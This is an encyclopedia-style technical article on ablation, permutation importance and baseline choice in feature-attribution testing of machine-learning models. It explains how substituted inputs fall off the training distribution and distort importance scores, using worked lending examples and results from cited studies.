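# Off-distribution inputs in ablation and counterfactual testing of neural networks

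## How a substitution test works and what can go wrong

Ablation and counterfactual testing are ways to find out how a trained neural network uses the information it receives. An analyst replaces one piece of that information, reruns the network and checks how the output changes. The analyst concludes that the piece mattered if the output changes a lot, and that the network made little use of it if the output barely changes. The word "ablation" comes from biology, where it means removing part of an organism, and the computer scientist Allen Newell applied it to artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. The method takes little computation and works on any model the analyst can run. People apply it to the columns of a table, the pixels of an image and the words of a text, and to parts inside a network, such as single neurons and attention heads (the units of a language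 model that carry information from one word to another).

Most networks have no way to mark a value as missing, so the tester has to replace a removed value with another one. The resulting input often never appeared in training.

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of features and returns an output, for example the probability that a borrower will repay. A feature is one input, such as a table column, a pixel, or a word. The training data come from a training distribution, which determines which feature values occur, how often, and in which combinations. Training adjusts f until its outputs on cases from this distribution are close to the right answers, as measured by a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The loss is computed only on these cases, so training does not check f's outputs on other inputs.

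Outside the training distribution, f's behavior depends on the network's design, its random initial weights and other accidents of training. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) demonstrates this on a small scale. Several networks trained only on the inputs 0 and 1 all predicted well at those two points but behaved differently between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same effect at full scale, in fields including medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. A single training procedure could return many models that were equally accurate on held-out data but behaved very differently in use.

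This behaviour is sometimes predictable. A network built from straight-line pieces continues its outermost piece indefinitely, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Predictable drift can still mislead, because in a test it would look like an effect of whichever feature the analyst replaced.

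### The test in steps

The analyst chooses a feature, chooses a substitute for it, reruns f with the substitute in place and everything else unchanged, and compares the results. For a single case the comparison is usually between two outputs: would this applicant have got the loan if the income had been higher? That is a counterfactual test. For a whole dataset it is usually between two average losses. Merrick (2019), in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, writes the second version out. With y for the right answer and z for the substitute,

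importance of feature i = average of L(f(x with z in place of xᵢ), y) − average of L(f(x), y)

where L is the loss. Merrick draws z at random from the values that the feature takes in the dataset, does this K times for each of N cases, and averages the N × K differences. (Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is a close relative.) He also attaches a confidence interval. The interval covers the luck of the draw and nothing more, so it shrinks as the draws accumulate, however strange the inputs they create.

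The choice of substitute leaves a good deal of room:

- A baseline is a fixed value, such as zero, the feature's mean or its value in a reference case.
- Permutation shuffles the feature's real values among the cases.
- Marginal sampling draws a value from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the other features.
- Conditional sampling draws from the values that the feature takes when the other features are as they are.
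- Inside a network, mean ablation inserts a component's average over a dataset, resample ablation its value on another, randomly chosen input, and activation patching its value from another run that the analyst has picked.

Retraining the model without the feature avoids substitutes altogether, at the price of testing a different model.

The right substitute depends partly on what the analyst wants to know. An auditor may want to know what the model relies on. A scientist may instead want to know what the data can predict, for instance whether a gene's activity carries information about a drug's effect. A refused applicant wants to know what would change the decision. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that no one substitute serves all of these purposes. They computed Shapley values, which give a feature's average contribution to a prediction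 over all orders in which features could be revealed, once with marginal and once with conditional sampling. For a model of loan default, they reset up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, starting with those ranked highest. Resetting features in the order of the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. They then took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40.

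Two analysts can disagree about whether a feature is relevant without either having made a mistake, because they may mean different things by "relevant". In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish statistical, predictive, functional and causal senses in which a feature may be irrelevant, and work out when they coincide. In one of their counterexamples, a model averages two identical features. Each feature is redundant once the other is known, but the function the model computes depends on both.

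### Two features that always agree

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a lender's records hold two yes/no features for each past customer, whether the person was employed (E) and whether they had a payslip (P). Half the customers had both and repaid, and the other half had neither and did not repay. E, P and the label (repaid or not) are therefore always equal in the records.

Training data of this kind contain only two (E, P) inputs, (1,1) and (0,0). Exactly four yes/no functions give the right answer on both, so no training record distinguishes them. One copies E, one copies P, one returns yes only if E and P are both 1 ("E and P"), and one returns yes if at least one of them is 1 ("E or P").

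| Model | Output for employed, no payslip (1,0) | Output for payslip, not employed (0,1) | Error rate on real cases | Error rate after resampling E | Error rate after resampling P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E and P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E or P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

To test E, the analyst replaces each E value with a random draw from the E column, so that it is 1 half the time regardless of the payslip value. The labels stay the same. The four combinations of substitute and payslip are now equally common. In the two where the substitute matches the payslip, the input is ordinary and every model is right. The other two never occur in the records. Model E follows the substitute and gets both wrong, for an error rate of 0.5. Model P ignores the substitute and makes no errors. "E and P" rejects the quarter of customers who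 repaid but whose substitute value is 0 (no job). "E or P" accepts the quarter who did not repay but whose substitute value is 1 (a job).

All four models started from an error rate of zero, so these figures are also the importance scores. For any model that fits the records, the score of E is

¼ × f(1,0) + ¼ × (1 − f(0,1))

and the only values of f in the formula are the two that training left open. More records of the same kind would not help, since they would contain the same two inputs.

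The analyst can tell what the data can predict without knowing which model the lender has, because either column alone predicts repayment perfectly and neither adds anything to the other. But what would change a decision again depends on how the model treats the unseen cases. If a refused applicant with no job and no payslip finds a job and changes nothing else, their input becomes (1,0). Model E and model "E or P" would then accept them, and the other two would still refuse.

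The model loses no information when the analyst scrambles E, because P carries all of it. A lender who deleted the E column could predict just as well from the remaining data, so the scores in the table must have another cause. An input or internal state is off-distribution if it is unlike anything that the training data or the network's normal operation produces. Off-distribution error is the part of a measured effect that comes from the model's behaviour on off-distribution cases rather than from losing the tested feature's information. It accounts for every non-zero score in the payslip example. In most real tests, a score combines this error with a real loss of information, and the two contributions can't be separated from the score alone.

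### Is it really an error?

Some researchers would consider the 0.5 for model E and the 0 for model P correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model as a device whose inputs cause its output, whatever the relations between the corresponding things in the world. To learn what an input does, one sets it by hand and leaves the others alone, which amounts to marginal sampling. Their example uses the same data as the payslip case, two yes/no features that are always equal, with a model that copies the first. Marginal sampling gives the second feature, which the model never reads, a Shapley value of zero, while conditional sampling gives it plus or minus a quarter, depending on the case.

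Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, start from the opposite principle, that two networks with identical outputs across a dataset should receive identical explanations, at least from methods that mark the important parts of an input. The four payslip models are an extreme violation of this principle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on off-distribution inputs extrapolation, since the model never trained on anything like them.

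In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) grant that if an analyst replaces a feature in the input to a trained model and changes nothing else, the replacement caused any change in the output. They object to how people interpret the result. Readers expect an importance score to show how the model learned to treat a feature as evidence. But the model had no chance to learn this for inputs unlike its training data, so the designer's choices and the random seed do much to determine its output on them. Hase et al. imagine a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words, which an analyst tests by replacing the word with a placeholder that means "hidden". Every such test compares the output for the real word with the output for the placeholder. All the explanations therefore depend on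 the placeholder's output, which no data shaped because the placeholder never occurred in training.

This seems the better way to draw the distinction. Model E's score of 0.5 correctly describes the function, and it is useful to anybody who expects employed people without payslips to start applying. But the score does not reflect any difference in how models E and P have treated customers so far. If f is a network and f(1,0) depends on the random seed, retraining it on the same records with a different seed could change the score from 0.5 to 0 without changing its accuracy.

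The effect doesn't require contrived yes/no functions either. E − P is zero on every record, so adding any multiple of it to a model doesn't change its predictions on real records. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example. Two features are identical, the target is unrelated to both, and the model outputs the first minus the second, which is always zero on the original data. The model's average squared error is 1. Resampling the first feature raises it to 3, which gives an importance of 2 to a feature with no predictive value.

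They then found the same pattern in a model that was not designed to show it. They trained a linear model with interaction terms on simulated data in which one feature was a nearly exact copy of another and neither was related to the target. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in held-out data, but it had also learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. This term is close to zero on the original data, where the two features nearly match, but not when the analyst permutes either one. Permutation importance therefore marked both features as relevant.

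Off-distribution behaviour can also hide a model's dependence on a feature. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The altered model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its Shapley value for sex was zero under marginal sampling, but conditional sampling gave similar explanations for the two models. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general result of this kind. If the data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, then for a given classifier and almost any target explanation, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the data and whose explanation closely matches the target.

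### When there is no problem

If the tested feature is independent of all the others, replacing it at random only produces combinations that the training distribution already contains. Suppose that employment and payslips were two separate coin flips, and that customers repaid only if they had both. Each of the four combinations would make up a quarter of the records, and training would rule out every model except "E and P". Resampling E would give an error rate of 0.25, as before, but this time every error would occur on a combination for which the training data had shown the correct output. The score would therefore measure how much accuracy the model loses without E. Chen and colleagues note that marginal and conditional sampling are also the same under independence, so that part of the dispute over which to use disappears.

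The other safe case is a model that is accurate everywhere, including where it had no training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, two of them strongly correlated. Permuting features in a fitted linear model ranked them correctly because the true relationship was also linear, so the model stayed accurate outside the range of its data. Random forests and neural networks trained on the same data overstated the importance of the correlated pair.

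An analyst with real data can rarely tell whether a model is in this position. Accuracy on held-out cases doesn't help, since all four payslip models get every one of those cases right. There may not even be a right answer to match. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffling the columns of an ordinary table can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Employed people without a payslip do exist, however, and a lender could find out whether they repay.

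## Zero, mean and other fixed substitutes for inputs

The easiest substitute to compute is a fixed baseline, such as zero or the column average for a value in a table, or black for part of an image. The test involves no random draws, so repeating it gives the same number. That number measures the effect of losing the feature's information only if the baseline is neutral for the model, which is hard to ensure.

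### Averages that no case has

Replacing inputs with their means can produce a case unlike any in the data, because the middle of the data can be empty. Suppose that two features, x and y, place the cases evenly around a circle of radius 1. Both means are 0, so replacing both features gives the centre of the circle, which is a full radius away from every real case. Replacing x alone also moves almost every case off the circle; for example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). A model that computes x² + y² returns 1 for every real case, but with 0 in place of x it returns y², which averages ½.

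Yes/no features have the same problem. If 30% of a lender's applicants own a home, the mean of the home-ownership column is 0.3, a value that no applicant has. In the payslip example, a model that returns E and one that returns E² agree on all four combinations of employment and payslip, but at the mean of E, which is 0.5, they return 0.5 and 0.25. Resampling at least uses values that occur in the column. For a feature with several categories, software usually stores one yes/no column per category and sets exactly one of them to 1 (a one-hot encoding). Replacing these columns with their means can describe an applicant as partly employed, partly retired and partly a student.

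Even a perfectly ordinary mean can mislead if the model's output curves as the feature changes. Let a model's predicted risk be the square of an applicant's debt as a share of income, and let half the applicants owe 0.2 of their income and half 0.8. At the mean of 0.5 the predicted risk is 0.25. The average of the real predictions is (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34. Replacing every applicant's debt with the mean therefore lowers the average prediction by 0.09, which is the variance of the debt shares. For other smooth functions,

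average of f(x) − f(average of x) ≈ ½ × f″(average of x) × variance of x

where f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply f curves. The gap disappears if f is a straight line. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove a matching result for Shapley values under marginal sampling. A single average case is the correct comparison for a linear model. For other models the analyst has to compare the case with many real cases, one at a time, and average the results.

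### Values that carry information

Zero can be an extreme value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so the model would treat a reading of zero as a sign of danger, not as missing information. Zero can also stand for a category or a missing answer. In an example from *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021), a table numbers four categories from 0 to 3, so zero is the first category. If clerks enter 0 whenever an applicant leaves the income box blank, zero means "not stated", and those applicants may default more often than others. If the analyst has standardised the column to mean 0 and variance 1, the zero baseline is the same as the mean baseline.

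Substituting any fixed value also changes nothing when the input already has that value, so the measured effect is zero however much the model relies on the input. For example, if mean income is the substitute, the measured effect of income is zero for an applicant with exactly the average income, even if the model uses no other input.

Integrated gradients, a popular method for explaining image classifiers, shares this blind spot. It moves the whole input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and gives feature i the score

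(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of f with respect to xᵢ along the line

The scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′). A feature at its baseline value scores zero, so a black baseline gives black pixels no credit even if they make up the object in the picture. Chen, Lundberg and Lee saw this effect in a network that classifies small photographs. Dark pixels were common, but they received little credit until the all-black baseline was replaced with 1,000 random training images, which gave them a large share.

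In medicine, a zero baseline can hide the disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied recordings of pressure in the gullet, where an absence of normal pressure can be the sign of illness. A zero baseline matches the recording in the region that a doctor would want to see marked. They instead generated a healthy version of each patient's image and used that as the baseline, which gave more accurate explanations on three medical datasets. The explanation then also depends on the model that generates the healthy image.

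Black patches can also act as evidence for an unrelated class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50, a standard image network. As they blacked out more squares, the predictions concentrated in a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that were unrelated to the photographs, including "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which a picture covered in black squares can resemble. With a quarter of the image gone, most predictions had little to do with what remained, and predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first.

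They then tried LIME, a method that switches regions of an image off and on and scores each region by its effect on the output. They ran it with eight different colours filling the switched-off regions. The top-ranked regions for one colour agreed with those for another barely more often than random choices would. Blacking out the top-ranked regions did not validate the rankings either, because a random ranking flipped the predictions about as fast as LIME's.

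In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour in view. Filling with the average colour instead of black helped inconsistently across their datasets. Without changing the network, they fit a linear correction to its output scores so that the prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the whole input. This reduced the drift towards particular classes on images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did. The correction needs little computation, but it cannot recover the tumour if masking has removed every trace of it from the output scores.

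### Ablation on tables: the BASED-XAI experiments

Researchers also use ablation to grade explanation methods. They rank the features with the method, replace them one at a time from the top, and measure how steeply the model's performance falls. A steeper fall is supposed to mean a better ranking. Haug and colleagues ran this test on five tabular datasets with four explanation methods. They found that the baseline used by the explanation method made a large difference, and that no baseline was best in every case. But they always replaced the ranked features with random noise, so their results could have depended on that choice too.

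Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, a study from the American bank Capital One, varied the two choices separately. They trained small neural networks on five tables: simulated data, census records, German credit applications, readings from body-worn motion sensors, and emails to sort into spam and genuine mail. The smallest had 1,000 rows and the largest 48,842. They ranked features with integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP. Each method needs reference values, which the study calls baselines even when they are samples of cases. It describes four: the median of each feature, a sample of training cases, a sample from the opposite class, and the five most similar cases. (Its total of 1,350 experiments implies a fifth.)

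To remove the ranked features, they replaced the values with one of three substitutes, which they call perturbations. The first was the feature's median, or the most common category if the feature was categorical. The second was a value drawn at random from the feature's column. The third, "max distance", was the possible value furthest from the real one, or any other category chosen at random if the feature was categorical.

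They added checks that they call guardrails. For the main one, they trained a model on shuffled labels, so that it had nothing to learn, and took its performance as a minimum. Removing information alone should not push a model below this level. If performance falls further, the most likely cause is off-distribution inputs. They also added four columns of random numbers to each table. A feature that ranks below the best of these is probably unimportant, and the curve beyond that point means little. Finally, they removed features in random order for comparison.

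On the simulated data they knew the true importance of each feature and so the shape that the curve should have. The median and the random draws gave curves of roughly that shape. Max distance made performance collapse within the first 15% of features and drop below the minimum. On the sensor and spam data it also produced steep falls, and some of its curves went up and down erratically as more features were replaced. The census curves sometimes stayed above the minimum, probably because many census features are categories, for which the substitute is still a real category. To summarise all this, Hameed and colleagues measured the area by which curves fell below the minimum before reaching the random columns:

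| Substitute for the removed features | Area below the minimum, features ranked case by case | Area below the minimum, one ranking for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Random draw from the column | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Max distance | 0.024 | 0.012 |

The payslip example shows how a model can do worse than guessing. Max distance replaces a yes/no feature with its opposite. If the analyst flips every E, model E gets every customer wrong, because the flipped values keep all of the information but reverse it. Its error rate is 1, whereas guessing gives 0.5. Sturmfels and colleagues suggested max distance for images to address the blind spot of fixed colours, and noted that it preserves a lot of information about the original.

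The minimum only detects gross failures, though. All four payslip models would have passed this check when the analyst resampled E, since none did worse than guessing.

The choice of baseline mattered mainly for explanations of single cases. Hameed and colleagues measured the area between each curve and the random-order curve above it, with a larger area meaning a better ranking. With a separate ranking for each case, the median baseline scored 0.081, the training sample 0.195 and the opposite class 0.229. With one ranking for the whole dataset, all three scored between 0.109 and 0.112. The blind spot may partly explain this, since a feature that gets no credit in cases near the median can still get credit in others. These averages include the max-distance runs, so the exact figures carry little weight.

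Their advice on categories is easier to apply. They replaced each category as a whole with another real category, rather than changing its yes/no columns one at a time. The curves became smoother, and the random columns correctly moved down the rankings.

### Choosing a baseline for images

Images allow more substitutes, including black, white, an average colour, a blur and noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the average of all ImageNet pictures is a uniform grey, which is not a typical photograph. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 substitutes on two image networks. For most substitutes, the networks confidently predicted some class even when the image contained nothing but the substitute. The substitutes that removed more information also took the image further off-distribution, measured by distance from the training data in the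 network's internal representation.

They then used the substitutes to grade explanation methods, and the methods' ranking depended on the substitute. This happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of pixels. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value. Adding noise that averages ½ changes the output by half the weight on average, whatever the pixel's value. Suppose one pixel has weight 1 and value 0.9, and another has weight 3 and value 0.1. Zeroing them changes the output by 0.9 and 0.3, so the first seems more important. Adding the noise changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second seems more important.

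A reverse test, which starts from the substitute and puts the most important pixels back first, ranked the methods more consistently. But about 80% of its score came from strongly off-distribution images, so the consistency doesn't show that the rankings are reliable. Picard and colleagues proposed computing a separate substitute image for each network that brings all the values entering its last layer close to zero. This image removed more information for a given distance from the training data. The resulting images differed greatly between networks, which suggests that no single image works as a blank input for all of them.

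Fill colours can also produce explanations that almost entirely miss the object. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, looked for small regions of an image that were enough to preserve its classification. For a photograph of an ibex, four fill values led to scraps of background with almost none of the animal. When they instead switched off the parts of the network that process the hidden regions, they got the head and horns. In tests with three networks and four datasets, regions found this way usually kept their classification on plain backgrounds more often than regions found with any of the fill values.

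How much the baseline matters also depends on the explanation method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored ordinary integrated gradients at 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image, where higher is better. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from baseline to image, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 and did best with black. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested another variant with 12 baselines. On one network, the five plain-colour baselines scored between 0.5368 and 0.5381 on a deletion test, while shuffling blocks of the image gave a worse score of 0.6587. For such a method, the choice between black and grey may matter little, but similar average scores do not mean that it marks the same pixels with each baseline, and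 the deletion test also has to replace the deleted pixels with something.

Some researchers choose a baseline for which the model's output is neutral. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the model's output favours no class. They give a procedure for finding one for each case, which they tested on synthetic data. A boundary contains many points, and using different ones as the baseline can give opposite explanations. Suppose the lender's model averages E and P. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) both give 0.5, so both are neutral, though neither occurs in the records. For a customer with a job and a payslip, the first baseline gives all the credit to the payslip and the second gives it all to the job.

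Another approach is to choose a baseline that contrasts usefully with the input. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses samples from tumour-free slides as the baseline for slides of tumour tissue, on the grounds that the dataset mean tends to favour the more common class. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses several baselines and gives less weight to the poor ones.

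### What one fixed value can show

If replacing a feature changes the output, the model's function depends on that feature somewhere, but the feature may not affect predictions on real inputs. For example, suppose a model computes x² + y², and this sum is the same for every real input. Replacing x with a fixed value can still change the output.

An unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one. With a baseline of 0 for employment, the model "E or P" makes no errors, because the payslip still gives the right answer, while "E and P" rejects every customer who repaid and has an error rate of 0.5. With a baseline of 1, the two error rates swap. An analyst who tried only one baseline would conclude that one of these models ignores employment, and the choice of baseline would determine which one. Trying both values exposes the problem here, but with many features there are too many combinations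 to try.

A fixed value is most useful when someone wants a comparison with that value. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. His age and sex accounted for much of the prediction when they compared him with the general population, but when they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more. They used samples of people, but someone using a single reference person also has to choose whom to compare with. A refused borrower may want to know how they differ from the average applicant, and American guidance on explaining refusals allows comparisons with average scores. The answer is easiest to trust if a real person could have submitted the application after one value is changed and the rest are left alone.

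## Permuted and randomly drawn substitutes

A fixed baseline can be a value that no case has, such as 0.3 homes. Shuffling a column's values among the cases avoids this problem because every substitute comes from a real case. The column also keeps its average, spread and categories. But shuffling breaks the column's links with the other columns, so it can combine values that never occur together.

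### Breiman's procedure

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced both the random forest and permutation importance, which Breiman designed for it. A decision tree sorts cases with yes/no questions about one feature at a time, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, until each case reaches a small group called a leaf. The tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree is built from its own random sample of the cases, with each question chosen from a random selection of the features.

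To score a feature, the analyst shuffles its column, leaving the other columns and the right answers in place, reruns the model and subtracts the original average loss from the new one. The analyst repeats this with new shuffles, averages the differences, restores the column and goes on to the next one. For a single shuffle, with π for a random reordering of the N cases,

importance of feature j = (1/N) × sum over i of [L(f(xᵢ with the value from case π(i) in place of xᵢⱼ), yᵢ) − L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)]

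Breiman measured each tree's loss on the cases left out of that tree's sample. For other models, analysts measure it on the training data or a held-out set. Merrick describes random draws, which have the same average as a shuffle. The shuffle differs only in using each value of the column exactly once.

An analyst who shuffles each of 20 features 30 times has to run the model over the data 601 times but does not have to retrain it. *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, uses 30 shuffles in its example and reports the mean and spread of the results. In its model of diabetes progression, shuffling body-mass index lowers the score by 0.176 ± 0.048, from 0.356 for the intact model. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) still names permutation importance as one of the two most common measures for forests, but notes that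 it forces them to extrapolate.

A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman also proposed in 2001, uses the same operation to show the direction of an effect. The analyst sets feature j to a value v in every case, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values:

partial dependence on feature j at v = average over all cases of f(xᵢ with v in place of xᵢⱼ)

Partial dependence plots, individual conditional expectation plots and permutation importance all draw on the same set of invented inputs, made by replacing a feature's value in each case with other values. These inputs form a grid with a row for each case and a column for each value of the feature. A partial dependence plot averages the model's outputs down each column, and an individual conditional expectation plot shows each row as a separate curve. Permutation importance picks one cell from each row at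 random and compares the model's loss on those inputs with its loss on the original data.

In the payslip example, the lender has never seen the combinations in half the cells of this grid. Going from no job to a job raises the partial dependence by 1 for model E, by 0 for model P and by ½ for the other two.

### Ten features with known coefficients

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that when a shuffle separates two correlated features, the score depends heavily on how the model extrapolates. In their example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column marks men as pregnant as often as women.

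To measure the effect they needed data for which they knew the right ranking, so they generated outcomes from the formula

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent except for x₁ and x₂, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units on 2,000 cases. They then ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

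With no correlation, all three models gave the right ranking, including the tie between x₁ and x₅. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still ranked the features correctly, but the forest and the network placed x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often placed x₁ and x₂ above x₉, which has a larger coefficient.

In a second experiment, they lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the number of cases. Weak correlations inflated the pair's ranks in small datasets, but this effect faded as the data grew. At high correlations, more data improved the ranks, but even with 5,000 cases the pair's average rank stayed at 5 or above, when it should have been 4, counting from the least important feature.

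Such errors matter when analysts use the scores to decide which features to keep. Someone who repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked feature could keep several features that are nearly identical and lose others that predict better. Hooker and colleagues also compared the usual ranking on hourly bicycle rental records with one from forests they retrained after each shuffle. Temperature ranked high on the usual measure and low on the other, and an analyst relying on the usual one might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

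Hooker and colleagues are concerned with analysts who use a model to learn about the process that produced the data. For that purpose, the right score is the one the true formula would receive. Their argument does not cover what they call a model audit, where the aim is to study the fitted model itself.

### Why linear models are safe

Hooker and Mentch prove why the linear model kept the right ranking. If a linear model is fitted by least squares and the loss is squared error, then the average over all shuffles is

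importance of feature j = 2 × β̂ⱼ² × variance of xⱼ

where β̂ⱼ is the feature's fitted coefficient. The proof is short. Replacing xᵢⱼ with another value moves the prediction by β̂ⱼ times the difference between the two values. The average squared difference between a value and a random draw from the same column is twice the column's variance, which gives the formula. The only other term multiplies this movement by the model's original errors, and it averages to zero because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature.

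The correlation between features does not appear in the formula. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it doesn't matter whether a shuffled case lands among the training data or far from it. A feature distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the features with a coefficient of 1 should score 1/6, or about 0.167, and x₁₀ should score 0.375.

The data still have to determine the coefficients. With 2,000 cases and so little noise, a correlation of 0.9 leaves a standard error of only about 0.02 on the coefficients of x₁ and x₂. But if two columns are identical, as in the payslip example, the models E and 3E − 2P fit the records equally well, so the records can't be used to choose between them. E's score is 0.5 in the first model and 4.5 in the second, and each score is correct for its model.

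The guarantee also no longer holds if the analyst adds products of features to the linear model. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with all pairwise products to the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features such as crime and tax rates. It predicted house values in the test data better than their forest or neural network. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its average squared error by about 220, although always guessing the mean price would give an error of only 84. Drawing substitutes consistent with the other features raised the error by only 0.72. The model's Shapley values were also unrealistic. The tax rate received a value of 448 for a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), because the calculation included invented inputs for which the model predicted prices as low as −1,000.

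### A forest in an empty corner

To explain the forest's error, Hooker and Mentch reduced the problem to two features with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect. On a plot of the two features, the 200 training cases lie along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and the other two corners are almost empty. Shuffling x₂ scatters the cases over the whole plot.

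Suppose a case has both features at 0.9 and the shuffle replaces its x₂ with 0.1, which moves it into an empty corner of the feature space. The right prediction is still 0.9. But because x₂ predicts x₁ well, some trees split first on whether x₂ is below 0.5. The training cases below that threshold mostly have low values of x₁ too. These trees group the altered case with those that have the highest x₁ among them, perhaps around 0.5, and so predict about 0.5. Trees that split first on x₁ predict about 0.9. If a quarter of the trees split first on x₂, the forest's prediction is 0.8. The shuffle has made the forest less accurate, so x₂ appears to have an effect that it does not have.

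Hooker and Mentch saw the same pattern when they averaged the predictions of 100 trained random forests. The lines of equal prediction were vertical where there were data, as they should be when only x₁ matters, but diagonal in the empty corners.

This explains why a useless feature gains importance, but not why both scores rose in the ten-feature simulation, where the correlated features x₁ and x₂ mattered equally. Their values nearly coincide, so they act almost like one feature with a coefficient of 2, larger than any other in the formula. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the forest therefore splits on the pair more often.

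A new random seed would not remove the error, because the error comes from how trees divide the space. An analyst who trains several forests may mistake close agreement between them for evidence that the scores are right.

### How neural networks fail differently

Unlike a decision tree's prediction, a neural network's output in a corner with no training data does not come from a particular group of training cases. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the same two-feature problem and found that the standard deviation of their outputs was small along the diagonal and grew quickly away from it. They compare this to fitting a high-degree polynomial, which can swing widely just outside the range of its data.

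Disagreement between networks raises importance scores even if the networks are right on average. If their outputs in the corner scatter around the correct value with variance v, the expected squared error there rises by v, because deviations in either direction add to the loss. Averaging the importance scores of many networks doesn't remove this increase, though averaging their outputs before computing the loss would remove much of it.

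Whether a network's scores are inflated also depends on how well it has learned the true relationship. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software, the forest's scores for the correlated pair were again inflated, but the network's scores stayed close to those for uncorrelated features. The network's average squared error was about 0.01, the same as the variance of the noise, so it had probably learned something very close to the linear formula. The forest's error was 0.12. On the Boston data, extrapolation had little effect on the forest's scores, but the network's score for access to main roads was about four times as high under free shuffling as with substitutes that fitted the other features. The type of model alone is therefore not enough to predict whether its scores are inflated.

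### Scores that are too low

Many users have heard the opposite warning, given in *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), that permutation can underestimate the importance of correlated features because the model can get similar information from the one left unshuffled. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) points out that the loss need not vanish even as the correlation approaches 1, since shuffling one of two near-copies produces pairs of values that do not occur in the data.

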